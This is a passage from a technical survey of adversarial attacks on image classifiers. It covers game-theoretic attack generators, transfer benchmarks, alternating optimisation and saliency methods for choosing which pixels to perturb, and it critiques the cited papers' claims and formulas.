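However, the classifier that performs best on altered images may do badly on unaltered ones, which a real target usually classifies well. Bose and colleagues therefore add the term $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[L(f(x),y)]$ to the payoff, where the average is over unaltered images from the attacker's own data. The classifier must then label unaltered images well too, and $\lambda$ sets how much this counts. They found that attacks were most effective with $\lambda$ above zero.

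### The equilibrium theorem

Bose and colleagues prove that the maximum and minimum can swap places without changing the value of the game. The theorem has four assumptions:

- The loss is convex in the classifier's output, as cross-entropy is.
- The distance between images is convex, as L∞ distance is.
- The generator can follow any rule that respects the budget (strictly, any measurable function).
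- The class $\mathcal{F}$ is convex, so if it contains two classifiers, it also contains the one that averages their outputs.

The proof treats the generator as a distribution $p_g$ of altered images and labels, because nothing else about it affects the payoff. The payoff is an average over $p_g$, so it is linear in $p_g$. The set of possible distributions is compact, and it is convex because a generator can use part of $z$ to choose randomly between two other generators. The payoff is also convex in the classifier, so a minimax theorem that Ky Fan published in 1953 allows the order of the minimum and maximum to be swapped. Meunier and colleagues reached a similar result by letting the designer randomise over classifiers, whereas this proof averages the classifiers' outputs.

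The class is convex if it contains every measurable function, or if it contains all linear classifiers built on the same fixed features. For logistic regression with labels $y = \pm 1$, the equilibrium has an explicit form. The best generator is

$$g^*(x,y) = x - y\,\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w^*)$$

provided that none of the weights in $w^*$ is zero. It shifts every image of a class by the same amount, towards the other class. The formula matches the fast gradient sign method, but $w^*$ belongs to a classifier already trained to withstand this shift, so neither player can gain by changing alone.

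### Images that no classifier in the class can label well

For a given generator, the lowest average loss that any classifier in $\mathcal{F}$ can reach is the $\mathcal{F}$-entropy:

$$H_{\mathcal{F}}(p_g) = \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x',y) \sim p_g}\big[L(f(x'),y)\big]$$

The best generator in the basic game maximizes the $\mathcal{F}$-entropy. If $\mathcal{F}$ contains every function, the best classifier predicts the true probability of each label given the altered image. The $\mathcal{F}$-entropy is then the ordinary conditional entropy, which measures how uncertain the label remains once the altered image is known.

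Suppose each image is a single brightness value, with a cat at 0.4 and a dog at 0.6. With a budget of 0.1, the generator can move both to 0.5. Every classifier must then give both the same label, so it gets one wrong, and its average loss is at least $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

With a budget of 0.05, the images reach 0.45 and 0.55, and an unrestricted classifier can still tell them apart with near certainty. But if $\mathcal{F}$ contains only logistic regressions with a weight of at most 10, the lowest possible loss is 0.47, up from 0.31 on the unaltered images. Common budgets are rarely large enough to make a photograph of a cat identical to one of a dog, so with real images the generator's ability to raise the loss probably depends mostly on the restrictions on $\mathcal{F}$.

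The small-budget case also shows a weakness in the guarantee, because the theorem gives a lower bound on the average loss of every classifier in the class but not on its error rate. The best logistic regression has a loss of 0.47 and still labels both images correctly.

A wider class of classifiers can only lower the $\mathcal{F}$-entropy, because the classifier has more options. Covering more possible targets therefore weakens the attacker's guarantee against each one. Bose and colleagues illustrate this with points arranged in two interlocking crescents. The best attack shifts each crescent as a block against linear classifiers, while against polynomial classifiers it pushes the corners of the crescents together and can force less loss.

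### The game with neural networks

In the experiments, both players are neural networks. The generator first compresses the image and uses the result to assign a probability to each of $K$ options, where $K$ is the number of classes. It draws one option at random, which may act as a target label for the attack. From the compressed image, the option and the correct label, it then produces a picture $s$ with pixel values between 0 and 1. The change to the original is

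$$\delta = \epsilon\,(s - x)$$

No pixel can change by more than $\epsilon$, and $x + \delta = (1-\epsilon)x + \epsilon s$ is always a valid image. But the formula leaves part of the budget unused, since a pixel at 0.5 can change by at most $\epsilon/2$ in either direction.

Training alternates between the generator and the classifier. The generator updates its parameters on one batch of images until it fools the classifier or has made 20 updates. The classifier then updates its parameters to lower its loss. Bose and colleagues got their strongest attacks when the classifier also went through adversarial training, and suggest that a robust classifier gives the generator more to learn from. To attack an unseen model, the attacker draws a random $z$ for each image, runs the generator once and submits the result.

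The theorem doesn't apply when the classifier and generator are neural networks with fixed architectures. Such classifiers don't form a convex class, because averaging the outputs of two networks doesn't generally give a function that one network of the same size can compute. The generator also can't follow every possible rule. Bose and colleagues argue that neural networks can still come close to the equilibrium because large enough ones can approximate almost any function, but they don't prove it. They also call the convergence of gradient training in such games an open question.

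Training also removes the guaranteed lower bound on the target's loss. It produces one classifier, and another in the class might have a lower loss on the altered images. The measured loss is thus an upper bound on the $\mathcal{F}$-entropy, while a guarantee for the attacker would need a lower bound. Only tests on separate targets can show how well a trained generator works.

### How it differs from a generative adversarial network

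A generative adversarial network (GAN) also trains a generator against a second network, called the discriminator. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator classifies each image as real or generated. In the ideal equilibrium, the generated images follow the same distribution as the real ones, and the discriminator can do no better than chance.

In the game by Bose and colleagues, the second network names an image's class, whereas a discriminator would judge whether the image is real. The budget keeps the altered images similar to the originals. A generator that returned real images unchanged would fool any discriminator, but it would fail in this game because a competent classifier would label them correctly.

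### Results on unseen models

Bose and colleagues used an L∞ budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03125 on CIFAR-10. They compared the generator with four gradient attacks designed to transfer, each with 100 steps. The momentum attack carries part of each step's direction into the next. The input diversity attack adds random resizing and padding, and the translation-invariant attack also smooths the gradient across neighbouring pixels. The skip gradient attack changes how gradients flow through networks with skip connections, which bypass some layers.

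In one experiment, the attacker knew the target's architecture, which was LeNet for MNIST and ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. The attacker's training data was either the same as the target's or similar to it. The table gives the percentage of altered images that the targets misclassified.

| Attack | MNIST, similar data | MNIST, same data | CIFAR-10, similar data | CIFAR-10, same data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
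| Momentum | 87.5 | 93.7 | 56.8 | 99.9 |
| Input diversity | 89.5 | 95.9 | 84.0 | 99.9 |
| Translation-invariant | 85.4 | 92.8 | 9.1 | 19.7 |
| Skip gradient | – | – | 60.5 | 99.8 |
| Generator | 89.5 | 98.9 | 87.0 | 98.5 |

When the attacker had only data similar to the target's training data, the generator tied with the input diversity attack on MNIST and beat it by three points on CIFAR-10. Three of the simpler attacks did slightly better than the generator on CIFAR-10 when the attacker had the training data itself. The generator's advantage on CIFAR-10 seems to depend on the attacker having incomplete knowledge.

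The advantage was larger when the target had a different architecture. The next table gives the average error rates, in per cent, across four other types of network on CIFAR-10. These networks misclassified 7% to 13% of the unaltered images.

| Source network | Input diversity | Generator |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 81.1 | 88.9 |
| DenseNet-121 | 65.9 | 91.4 |
| VGG-16 | 62.1 | 91.2 |
| Wide ResNet | 84.9 | 72.3 |

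Input diversity was the best of the four gradient attacks for every source. The Wide ResNet result is in the paper's appendix, along with a second version of the generator that reached 90.7%. The average improvement of 29.9% reported in the main text is relative and covers only the other three sources. The generator can clearly transfer well, but the difference between its two versions suggests the result depends heavily on the details of training.

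Bose and colleagues also attacked networks trained to resist attacks. Some had gone through ensemble adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples made using other networks. Against these, the generator caused error rates of 50% to 87% on MNIST and 41% to 52% on CIFAR-10. It beat the best gradient attack in all eight cases, by 2 to 27 percentage points.

The attack had much less effect on the robust networks that Mądry and colleagues had released, raising the error from 0.8% to 5.9% on MNIST and from 12.9% to 21.6% on CIFAR-10. These figures may understate the networks' vulnerability because the attack started from undefended source models, a problem that Fenaux and colleagues later measured.

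### Generators in recent tests

Most later generators train against a fixed source network, so the classifier, the second player in the game, no longer adapts to the attack. *NAT* (2025) describes how the training objective has changed from GAP, an early generator that maximised cross-entropy on the source network, to LTP and BIA, which push the altered image away from the original in one of the network's intermediate layers. GAMA and PDCL add guidance from CLIP, a model that links images with text. Early targeted attacks needed a separate generator for each target label, but newer ones, discussed in *Dual-Flow* (2025), use a generator that takes the label as an input.

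Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) made the largest recent comparison in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. They tested attacks on 1,000 ImageNet-type images with an L∞ budget of 16/255. Most attacks used ResNet-50 as the source. The table gives the success rate (%) of the best untargeted method of each kind. The average covers eight ordinary networks, including the source, and five defences. One of the eight networks is ViT, a vision transformer, whose architecture is very different from ResNet-50's. One of the defences is DiffPure, which tries to clean the image with a diffusion model.

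| Kind of attack | Average | ViT | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained generator (LTP) | 75.1 | 53.5 | 26.0 |
| Improved gradient steps (MEF) | 77.5 | 68.4 | 44.3 |
| Fine-tuned source network (DRA) | 86.4 | 75.3 | 75.3 |
| Transformed inputs (OPS) | 91.2 | 90.6 | 88.9 |

The best generator comes close to the best method based on improved gradient steps but is well behind the best attack overall. The ViT results no longer support the criticism in *NAT* that step-by-step attacks transfer poorly between very different architectures, though it was fair for older methods.

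Wang and colleagues warn against comparing different kinds of attack too directly, because an attacker can combine them. Many recent gradient attacks compute gradients for several altered copies of the image at every step, which takes a lot of computation. A trained generator is still faster because it needs only one forward pass per image, as *AIM* (2025) notes.

This comparison does not include the generator by Bose and colleagues. The four gradient attacks it beat in 2020 average only 38% to 50% in the new tests, so the old results are little evidence of how it would do against today's best methods. Bose and colleagues described scaling the game to ImageNet as a major challenge.

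M3D ("minimizing maximum model discrepancy") is a more closely related targeted attack. It trains a generator with two discriminators to reduce both the disagreement between them and the classification loss for the target label. This is meant to stop the generator from relying on the quirks of a single model. M3D had the highest average success rate among the generators, at 46.8%. The best targeted attack overall, L2T, which learns how to transform the image at each step, reached 56.6%. Both succeeded only 0.2% of the time against an adversarially trained network.

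Some of the gradient attacks contain a small game of their own. One of them, reverse adversarial perturbation, chooses the altered image $x'$ by solving

$$\max_{x'}\ \min_{\|n\|_\infty \le \epsilon_n}\ L(\theta,\, x' + n,\, y)$$

The second player adds a small change $n$ that weakens the attack as much as possible. If the loss stays high despite this change, it is high throughout the region around the image, so the image is more likely to fool a slightly different network. This attack averages 53.6%, compared with 38.3% for the plain momentum attack. MEF, the best gradient method in the table, also solves a max-min problem over the image's neighbourhood. The game formulation therefore remains useful for transfer attacks, even where the opponent is no longer a classifier in training.

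### A leader who attacks and a network that retrains

*Game Theoretical Adversarial Deep Learning with Variational Adversaries* (Chivukula, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes a Stackelberg game in which the attacker leads and a convolutional network follows by retraining. The attacker tries to make the network mistake one class for another, such as a handwritten 5 for an 8. Each pair of classes has its own game.

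The attacker doesn't change pixels directly. A variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, first turns each image into a vector of means $\mu$ and a vector of variances $\sigma$. With the usual setting, each vector has 50 numbers. The attacker's strategy is a pair of changes, $\alpha^\mu$ and $\alpha^\sigma$, which apply to every image of the attacked class. The autoencoder then turns $(\mu + \alpha^\mu,\ \sigma + \alpha^\sigma)$ back into an image. The payoff is the network's error on the attacked class minus a cost for the size of the changes:

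$$J = \text{error} - \lambda\,\big(\|\alpha^\mu\| + \|\alpha^\sigma\|\big)$$

In this formula, $\lambda$ is the weight of the cost. The game is not zero-sum because each player also has costs that the other doesn't gain from.

The attacker searches for good changes with simulated annealing, which takes random steps and sometimes accepts a worse position to avoid getting stuck. It adjusts one number at a time, starting in the direction of the other class, and alternates between the two vectors. The network then retrains on the original and altered images, and the attacker searches again.

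Chivukula and colleagues give two different stopping rules. In their description, the game stops when the attacker's payoff falls, but in the printed algorithm it stops when the payoff has risen and the network's error exceeds 15%. They call the end point a Nash equilibrium, but neither rule checks whether a player could still gain by changing strategy.

The attacker also differs from a Stackelberg leader, which would judge each attack by the error that remains after the network has retrained. This attacker measures the error on the current network, before it retrains. The procedure is therefore closer to the alternating rounds that Hamm and Mehra studied.

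The tests used MNIST digits and small photographs from VGGFace2, a collection of celebrity faces. The error in the table is 100 minus the F1 score, which reflects both missed and false identifications. The figures are averages over seven pairs of digits and eight pairs of people, and the test sets under attack contain both altered and unaltered images.

| Network | Test images | MNIST | VGGFace2 |
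|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Unaltered | 2.4 | 14.9 |
| Original | Under attack | 21.6 | 34.5 |
| Trained on genetic-search attacks | Under attack | 27.2 | 54.5 |
| Retrained on this game's attacks | Under attack | 5.3 | 15.2 |

The third row comes from an earlier method by Chivukula and Liu, which used a genetic algorithm. The algorithm keeps a population of candidate attacks, selects those with the highest payoffs, and combines and randomly alters them to produce the next generation. A network trained on these attacks was no better protected against the newer method's attacks than the original network was.

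Chivukula and colleagues conclude that their retrained network is the most secure, but their test can't support such a broad claim. It used the same changes $\alpha^\mu$ and $\alpha^\sigma$ that the network had trained on, and the attacker could not search again after the retraining. Hamm and Mehra's retrained network also resisted the old attack but failed against a new one.

It is also unclear how many of the altered pictures count as adversarial examples. The game penalizes changes to the compressed version of a picture but doesn't limit changes to its pixels. Some published examples have visible edits, such as sunglasses with a different shape, or a 9 with extra pixels where it resembles an 8. If enough of the digit changes, a person might also read it as an 8, and the network would not be making a mistake.

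### Why alternating updates can cycle

The two-by-two game between defences X and Y and attacks A and B shows how the optimisation method matters. Let $u$ be the designer's probability of playing X minus its equilibrium value of 0.375, and let $v$ be the attacker's probability of playing A minus 0.5. Accuracy is $55 + 80uv$. Under gradient updates, the designer changes $u$ in proportion to $v$ to raise accuracy, and the attacker changes $v$ in proportion to $-u$ to lower it.

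Suppose that the players start at a distance of 0.1 from the equilibrium and each moves by 0.1 times the other's current value.

| Method | Values used for each step | Distance after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous steps | Both players use the old values | 0.164 |
| Alternating steps | The attacker uses the designer's new value | about 0.10 |
| Extragradient | Both players use values from a trial step | 0.061 |

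When both players update simultaneously, they spiral away from the equilibrium, and when they alternate, they circle it indefinitely. In the extragradient method, both players take a trial step, compute the gradients there, then return to where they started and use those gradients for the real step. Each player responds to where the other is heading, so they spiral towards the equilibrium. Bose and colleagues trained their networks with ExtraAdam, which combines this method with Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter.

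Both gradient methods need a differentiable payoff and access to the parameters of both players. The attacker can meet both requirements in the no-box game because it owns the representative classifier. The extragradient method computes two gradients per step, which roughly doubles the computation. It converges in this simple game, but a neural network's loss has a much more complicated shape. Training may settle at a point where gradient steps no longer change either player, although a larger change would still help one of them.

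Genetic search and simulated annealing need only the payoff of each candidate, so they work when the attacker can't compute gradients, but they take many trials. In the method by Chivukula and colleagues, one pass over the 100 numbers it searches can take up to about 10,000 trials, each of which tests the network on a set of altered images. Searching the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit in the same way would take about eight times as many. The search can also stop at an attack that no small change improves, even if a much better one exists.

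Cycling can also occur without gradients, but keeping old attacks in the training data reduces the risk. Chivukula and colleagues collect the altered images from successive rounds and train the final network on them. Bose and colleagues suggest training the classifier partly on gradient attacks from an earlier stage.

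## How salient regions of an image are found

In the games described so far, an attacker plays against a classifier that can change. When a feature player and a pixel player attack a fixed classifier instead, the image must first be divided into regions. A typical ImageNet photograph has about 50,000 pixels, so regions that identify the important ones can greatly shorten the search.

### Salient to a viewer or to the classifier

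A region of an image is salient to a viewer if people look at it or use it to recognise the object, and salient for the classifier if changing it has a large effect on the output. These regions may overlap, but a network that recognises boats partly by the water around them is sensitive to pixels that a person would ignore.

An attacker can estimate which regions of an image a viewer finds salient without access to the classifier, but measuring which regions the classifier is sensitive to requires outputs or gradients from it or a stand-in model.

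| Method | What it finds or measures | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| SIFT keypoints | Spots darker or lighter than their surroundings | The image |
| Superpixels | Groups of similar pixels | The image |
| Gaze prediction | Where people are likely to look | The image and a model of human gaze |
| Hand-drawn masks | What a person considers important | Someone to mark each image |
| Grey-box ranking | How much each pixel affects the output | The classifier's output scores |
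| Jacobian-based saliency map | How each class score changes with each pixel | The whole model |

Authors sometimes mix up the two meanings of "salient". *MS-GAGA* (Ho, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes part of its attack on deepfake detectors as focusing on "visually salient regions". But its map is the gradient of a detector's loss, so it shows where the detector is sensitive, which may not be where a person looks.

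### SIFT keypoints

Wicker and colleagues wanted an attack that needs no knowledge of the network, so they chose the scale-invariant feature transform (SIFT). David Lowe's algorithm finds distinctive points in an image without using a neural network. It has four main steps:

1. Blur the image by several different amounts and subtract each blurred copy from the next. A wider blur removes larger details, so each difference keeps only details of a certain size. The algorithm then halves the image's width and height and repeats the process to find larger details.
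2. Look for extreme values. A pixel qualifies if it is higher or lower than all its neighbours, both in its own copy and in the copies with slightly more and slightly less blur.
3. Work out the exact position of each extreme in the original image. These points are the keypoints.
4. Give each keypoint a size and a response strength. Wicker and colleagues explain that response strength reflects how well the keypoint persists across different amounts of blur.

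A lit traffic light in a dark housing would probably produce a strong keypoint, while a clear sky would produce few or none.

Wicker and colleagues argue that when any visual system mislabels an object, the basic structure of the image must have played a part. Changing the most prominent parts of that structure should therefore be a good way to fool a network. They warn against assuming that SIFT and a neural network detect the same features. Their search starts with SIFT's weights and adjusts them according to how the network responds.

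SIFT finds largely the same keypoints in an image after it is rotated or resized. Wicker and colleagues used this property to answer a claim that adversarial examples stop working when the camera moves. They altered a photograph of traffic lights to fool YOLO, an object recognition network, then printed it and photographed the print from several angles and distances. YOLO still mistook the lights for objects such as ovens and microwaves.

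The test shows that at least one printed adversarial example works from several viewpoints. SIFT may not be the reason, because YOLO doesn't use SIFT and the test didn't include changes chosen another way for comparison.

### From keypoints to pixels

Keypoints don't cover every pixel, so Wicker and colleagues place a two-dimensional Gaussian, or bell curve, on each one. In a standard Gaussian mixture, the probability of drawing the pixel at $(u,v)$ is proportional to

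$$G(u,v) = \sum_i w_i\, g_i(u)\, h_i(v), \qquad w_i = \frac{r_i}{\sum_j r_j}$$

Here $r_i$ is the response strength of keypoint $i$, and $g_i$ and $h_i$ are bell curves centred on its horizontal and vertical positions, with the keypoint's size as their width. Pixels near strong keypoints are the most likely to be chosen, but every pixel has some chance.

The formula in the paper is different. It builds the two axes separately and multiplies the keypoints' curves together where a mixture would add them:

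$$G_x(u) = \prod_i w_i\, g_i(u), \qquad G_y(v) = \prod_i w_i\, h_i(v)$$

Suppose an image has two keypoints of equal strength and size, at (5, 5) and (20, 20), far enough apart that their curves barely overlap.

| Formula | Location of the peaks |
|---|---|
| Standard mixture | (5, 5) and (20, 20) |
| Separate sum for each axis | (5, 5), (20, 20), (5, 20) and (20, 5) |
| Separate product for each axis, as printed | (12.5, 12.5) |

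The product puts its only peak midway between the keypoints, where there is nothing of interest. The weights don't affect the curve's shape, because they only multiply the whole curve by a constant. With 100 keypoints of equal size, the peak would be a tenth as wide as each original curve. This doesn't fit the method's purpose, so the product sign is almost certainly a misprint for a sum.

Replacing the product with a sum does not solve the problem of the separate axes. In the example, half of the draws would still land near (5, 20) or (20, 5), where there are no keypoints. With ten equally strong keypoints in well-separated rows and columns, only a tenth of the draws would land near a keypoint.

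The search itself may avoid both problems. In the appendix, Wicker and colleagues describe drawing a keypoint according to its weight, then drawing a pixel from that keypoint's own two curves, which gives exactly the standard mixture. If the software follows that description, the problems are only in the printed formula.

### Whether SIFT beats a random choice

Wicker and colleagues say, but don't test, that their search would learn which regions matter even from a random starting distribution, only more slowly. They compare their attack with the Carlini-Wagner and Jacobian-based attacks, but these differ from it in far more than the choice of region. A fair test would run the same search twice with the same number of queries, once with SIFT keypoints and once with keypoints of the same sizes and strengths at random positions.

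SIFT may help somewhat, because objects usually have more edges and contrast than a plain background, so keypoints should often fall on the object. But a busy background also produces keypoints, and SIFT gives an image the same map regardless of the classifier or target label.

Wicker and colleagues changed an image towards four different target labels (crane, fountain, castle and bell) and let the search adjust the weights each time. The resulting saliency maps differed only subtly between targets, but Wicker and colleagues consider the differences crucial. Each run was a single pass with no refinement and changed between 572 and 2,553 pixels, so these runs are weak evidence of how efficient a well-tuned search would be.

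### Ranking pixels by their effect

A more direct way to find the pixels a classifier is sensitive to is to change each one and measure how much the output changes. Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, computed these sensitivities while measuring robustness and reused them to draw saliency maps. For one image, the map for AlexNet had a large bright area where small changes could alter the label, while the map for VGG-16, a deeper network, showed no vulnerable area.

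Wu and colleagues adapted this method for their game. They rank the pixels by sensitivity, divide the ranking into groups, and treat each group as a feature. Suppose six pixels have sensitivities of 0.9, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.0. Dividing the ranking into two groups of three puts the first, third and fifth pixels in one feature and the rest in the other. A feature can therefore consist of pixels scattered across the image.

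Every pixel value belongs to exactly one feature, whereas the keypoints' curves in the Gaussian mixture overlap. Choosing a feature therefore rules out every pixel outside it, while choosing a keypoint only makes some pixels more likely to be selected. If both players want the nearest adversarial example, how the pixels are divided into features mainly affects how quickly they find it. If the feature player is hostile, a different division can change the result.

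Wu and colleagues illustrate the ranking with two images, each divided into ten features. In a CIFAR-10 picture of a ship, the most sensitive features roughly trace the ship's outline, and changing one value in any of the top three changes the label. In a photograph of a 70 speed limit sign, changing one pixel in any of the top five does the same. The ranking finds vulnerable pixels in these images, but two examples are too few to establish how reliable it is.

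The method needs the classifier's output scores and many queries. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so raising and lowering each one once takes 6,144 queries, while SIFT needs none. The ranking may also become outdated as the attack proceeds, since a pixel's effect can depend on which other pixels have already changed.

Wu and colleagues also illustrate dividing an image into superpixels, small groups of similar pixels, using K-means clustering on colour. The algorithm starts with $K$ centres, assigns each pixel to the most similar centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. If similarity is based on position as well as colour, the groups tend to form compact patches. Superpixels often follow the edges of objects, but they don't show which patch matters most, so the feature player has to find that out during the search.

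In later tests, the grey-box version of the game needed to change far fewer pixels than the older SIFT version. This doesn't show which version's regions are better, because the two also use different search algorithms.

### Following the gradients of every class

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues introduced in 2015, replaces trial changes with gradients. The Jacobian is a table of how fast each class's output changes with each pixel value. For a target label $t$, the attack gives pixel $i$ the score

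$$S_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a_i < 0 \text{ or } b_i > 0 \\ a_i\,|b_i| & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$$a_i = \frac{\partial F(x)_t}{\partial x_i}, \qquad b_i = \sum_{j \neq t} \frac{\partial F(x)_j}{\partial x_i}$$

The first gradient, $a_i$, measures how the target class's output changes as the pixel's value increases, and $b_i$ measures the combined change in the outputs of all the other classes. A pixel scores above zero only if raising its value increases the target class's output and decreases the combined output of the others.

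The outputs can be either probabilities or logits. Probabilities add up to 1, so whatever the target gains, the other classes lose. This means $b_i = -a_i$, and the score is $a_i^2$ for pixels that help the target. With logits, $a_i$ and $b_i$ can vary independently.

| Pixel | Effect on target ($a_i$) | Effect on others ($b_i$) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | −4 | 4 |

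Pixel 2 helps the target most but scores zero because it also helps the other classes.

The attack chooses pixels greedily, without planning ahead. It changes the highest-scoring pixel, recomputes the gradients and repeats until the classifier gives the target label or the attack reaches its limit on changed pixels. It never reverses a change, even if that change later turns out to be unnecessary.

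The original version picks pixels in pairs and scores each pair on the sum of its two pixels' gradients. In the example, pixels 2 and 3 together have an effect of 4 on the target and −3 on the others, which gives a score of 12. Pixel 2 can therefore be useful in a pair even though it scores zero alone. The best pair is 1 and 3, with a score of 15.

Scoring every pair of pixels takes a lot of computation for large images. An MNIST digit has 306,936 pairs, while a 224-by-224 ImageNet photograph has about 1.26 billion.

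### Sharing credit between regions

Scoring pixels one at a time misses changes that work only in combination. The Shapley value, a standard method from cooperative game theory, accounts for these combinations by dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. Here the players are the regions of the image, not the feature player and the pixel player.

Let $v(S)$ be the fall in the correct class's probability when the attacker changes the set of regions $S$. With $n$ regions in the full set $N$, the Shapley value of region $i$ is

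$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The term in brackets is the extra fall from changing region $i$ after a given set of regions has already been changed. The fraction weights each set so that the sum is region $i$'s average contribution over every order in which the attacker could change the regions.

Suppose an image has three regions, A, B and C. Changing A or B alone does not affect the probability, but changing both lowers it by 0.6. Changing C lowers it by 0.2 whether or not A or B has changed.

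| Region | Effect alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.3 |
| B | 0 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Ranking the regions by individual effect puts C first, although the attacker would do better to change A and B together. Region A adds 0.6 if it is changed after B and nothing if it is changed before. The two orders are equally common, so A's Shapley value is 0.3. The Shapley values of the three regions add up to 0.8, the effect of changing all three.

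The interaction between two regions is the difference between their joint effect and the sum of their separate effects. In the example, it is 0.6 for A and B. It is zero for A and C, because each has the same effect whether or not the other has changed.

Ruan, Wu and colleagues suggest using their pixel sensitivities to estimate how much each player contributes in such games. Wu and colleagues note that other researchers already use Shapley values to explain a network's decisions, but their own game uses the simpler ranking.

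One reason to prefer a ranking is that it takes less computation. Exact Shapley values require the effect of every possible set of regions, which is manageable for ten regions (1,024 sets) but not for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit ($2^{784}$ sets). An attacker with more than a few dozen regions has to estimate the values by sampling random orderings of the regions.

Shapley values can also mislead an attacker with a small budget, because they average over sets of every size, while the attacker needs the best set of a particular size. In the example, if the attacker can change only one region, C is the right choice despite having the lowest value.

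### In the object or in the background

Researchers disagree about which part of the image an attacker should change. Some argue for changing the object because it has more influence on the label, so a smaller change should be enough. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 result by Dong and colleagues that changes to the object fool classifiers more effectively than changes to the background.

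People pay less attention to the background, which is an argument for changing it rather than the object. In *Towards Robustness against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples*, Tong, Guo and colleagues (2020) argue that an attack doesn't have to be invisible as long as it doesn't look suspicious, and that a large change to the object can destroy its meaning. In their example, bears remain easy to recognise after changes of up to 40/255 to the background, while changes of the same size to the bears make the picture more ambiguous.

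Tong and colleagues give the attacker two budgets, a small one for the foreground and a larger one for the background. In one illustration, these are 4/255 and 20/255 in L∞ distance. The attacker then maximises

$$L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y) + \lambda\, S(x+\delta)$$

The term $S$ is the share of a viewer's attention that falls on the foreground, as predicted by DeepGaze II, a model of where people look. A larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on keeping the background inconspicuous. The attack uses projected gradient descent. It takes separate steps for the foreground and background, then merges them before computing the next gradient.

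DeepGaze II can also separate the foreground from the background. It predicts a gaze density for every pixel, and pixels above the midpoint between the lowest and highest densities become the foreground. Alternatively, a segmentation network can outline the object directly. The foreground usually takes up about 50–60% of the image.

Tong and colleagues report that the attack is much stronger than ordinary projected gradient descent and defeats leading defences. Its greater strength is expected, because it can make every change the ordinary attack can and may also change the background by five times as much. The result shows that classifiers rely on the background enough for large changes there to mislead them. It is compatible with Dong and colleagues' result because it doesn't show that a change of a given size works better in the background than elsewhere.

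DeepGaze II also measures suspicion only indirectly. It predicts where people look, but a viewer may find a noisy background odd after only a brief glance.

### Recent attacks

Ho and colleagues combine a saliency-guided attack with several other techniques. For each fake portrait, they produce one altered copy with an improved gradient attack and another with the saliency-guided attack. They then keep the version that does better on a score combining success against the detectors with similarity to the original. The saliency-guided attack updates the image by

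$$x^{k+1} = x^k + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g^k) \odot |g^0|$$

where $g^k$ is the gradient at step $k$, $g^0$ is the gradient at the original image, and $\odot$ multiplies the two pixel by pixel. At the first step, the sign and size of the same gradient combine to give the gradient itself. The first "saliency-guided" step is therefore an ordinary gradient step. Later steps differ only in that they keep the original sizes while updating the signs.

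The test used 1,403 fake images and two detectors. It measured similarity with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns in two images and equals 100 for identical images.

| Attack | ResNet-50 fooled (%) | DenseNet-121 fooled (%) | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 56.3 | 56.6 | 73.4 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 73.7 | 71.0 | 91.3 |
| MS-GAGA | 99.6 | 98.8 | 69.0 |

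MS-GAGA fools the detectors far more often, but its images are the least similar to the originals. On the combined score, it beats the Carlini-Wagner attack by only about 4% (1,921 to 1,855).

These figures are for the whole system, so they don't show how much the saliency map contributes. Ho and colleagues say that adjusting contrast and brightness and adding a natural-looking noise pattern was key to reaching 99%.

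Jiang and colleagues aim to protect the main object in an image, which they call the subject. Their attack is unrestricted, meaning that it is not limited to small perturbations and can generate a new image of the same subject in a different scene. Strong attacks of this kind often distort the subject, so Jiang and colleagues add a second, less prominent object, called a carrier, to the background to absorb part of the change.

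The method works because the attack rescales the gradient to a fixed length at each step. Suppose the gradient has length 3 in the subject and 4 in the rest of the image. The total length is $\sqrt{3^2+4^2} = 5$, so the subject's update is 3/5, or 0.6, of the full length. If a carrier adds a gradient of length 12, the total becomes $\sqrt{3^2+4^2+12^2} = 13$ and the subject's update falls to 3/13, or 0.23.

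Jiang and colleagues prove that this reduction always occurs if the carrier has some effect on the target class and the other gradients stay the same. In practice, a new object may change those gradients too. They acknowledge that the proof concerns the size of each update and doesn't guarantee that the subject will look intact in the final image.

They report that carriers preserve the subject better and improve transfer to other classifiers, especially when the carrier resembles the target class. In the strongest version, the carrier is itself an example of the target class. If the target is "teapot" and the background contains a teapot, a classifier that outputs "teapot" has identified a real but less prominent object in the image, which is a lesser mistake than detecting a teapot where there is none. The versions with a carrier from a different class are better evidence of an attack on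 the classifier.

Designers of defences also have to choose where to allow changes. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, train a network on adversarial examples that leave the salient region untouched. They argue that ordinary adversarial training destroys fragile but useful details of the object, which lowers accuracy on unaltered images. An earlier method, pixel-reweighted adversarial training, does nearly the reverse by allowing smaller changes outside the regions that most influence the network's output.

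Redgrave and Czajka tested both kinds of salience on photographs of birds, using outlines drawn by people and maps made from gradients. Their gradient map keeps the smallest set of pixel values that accounts for at least half of the total gradient. If four values have gradients of 5, 3, 1 and 1, the map contains only the first. The gradients come from a separate, adversarially trained network, because earlier studies found that such networks produce maps that are easier for people to interpret. Using such a network can bring the gradient map closer to what a person would mark.

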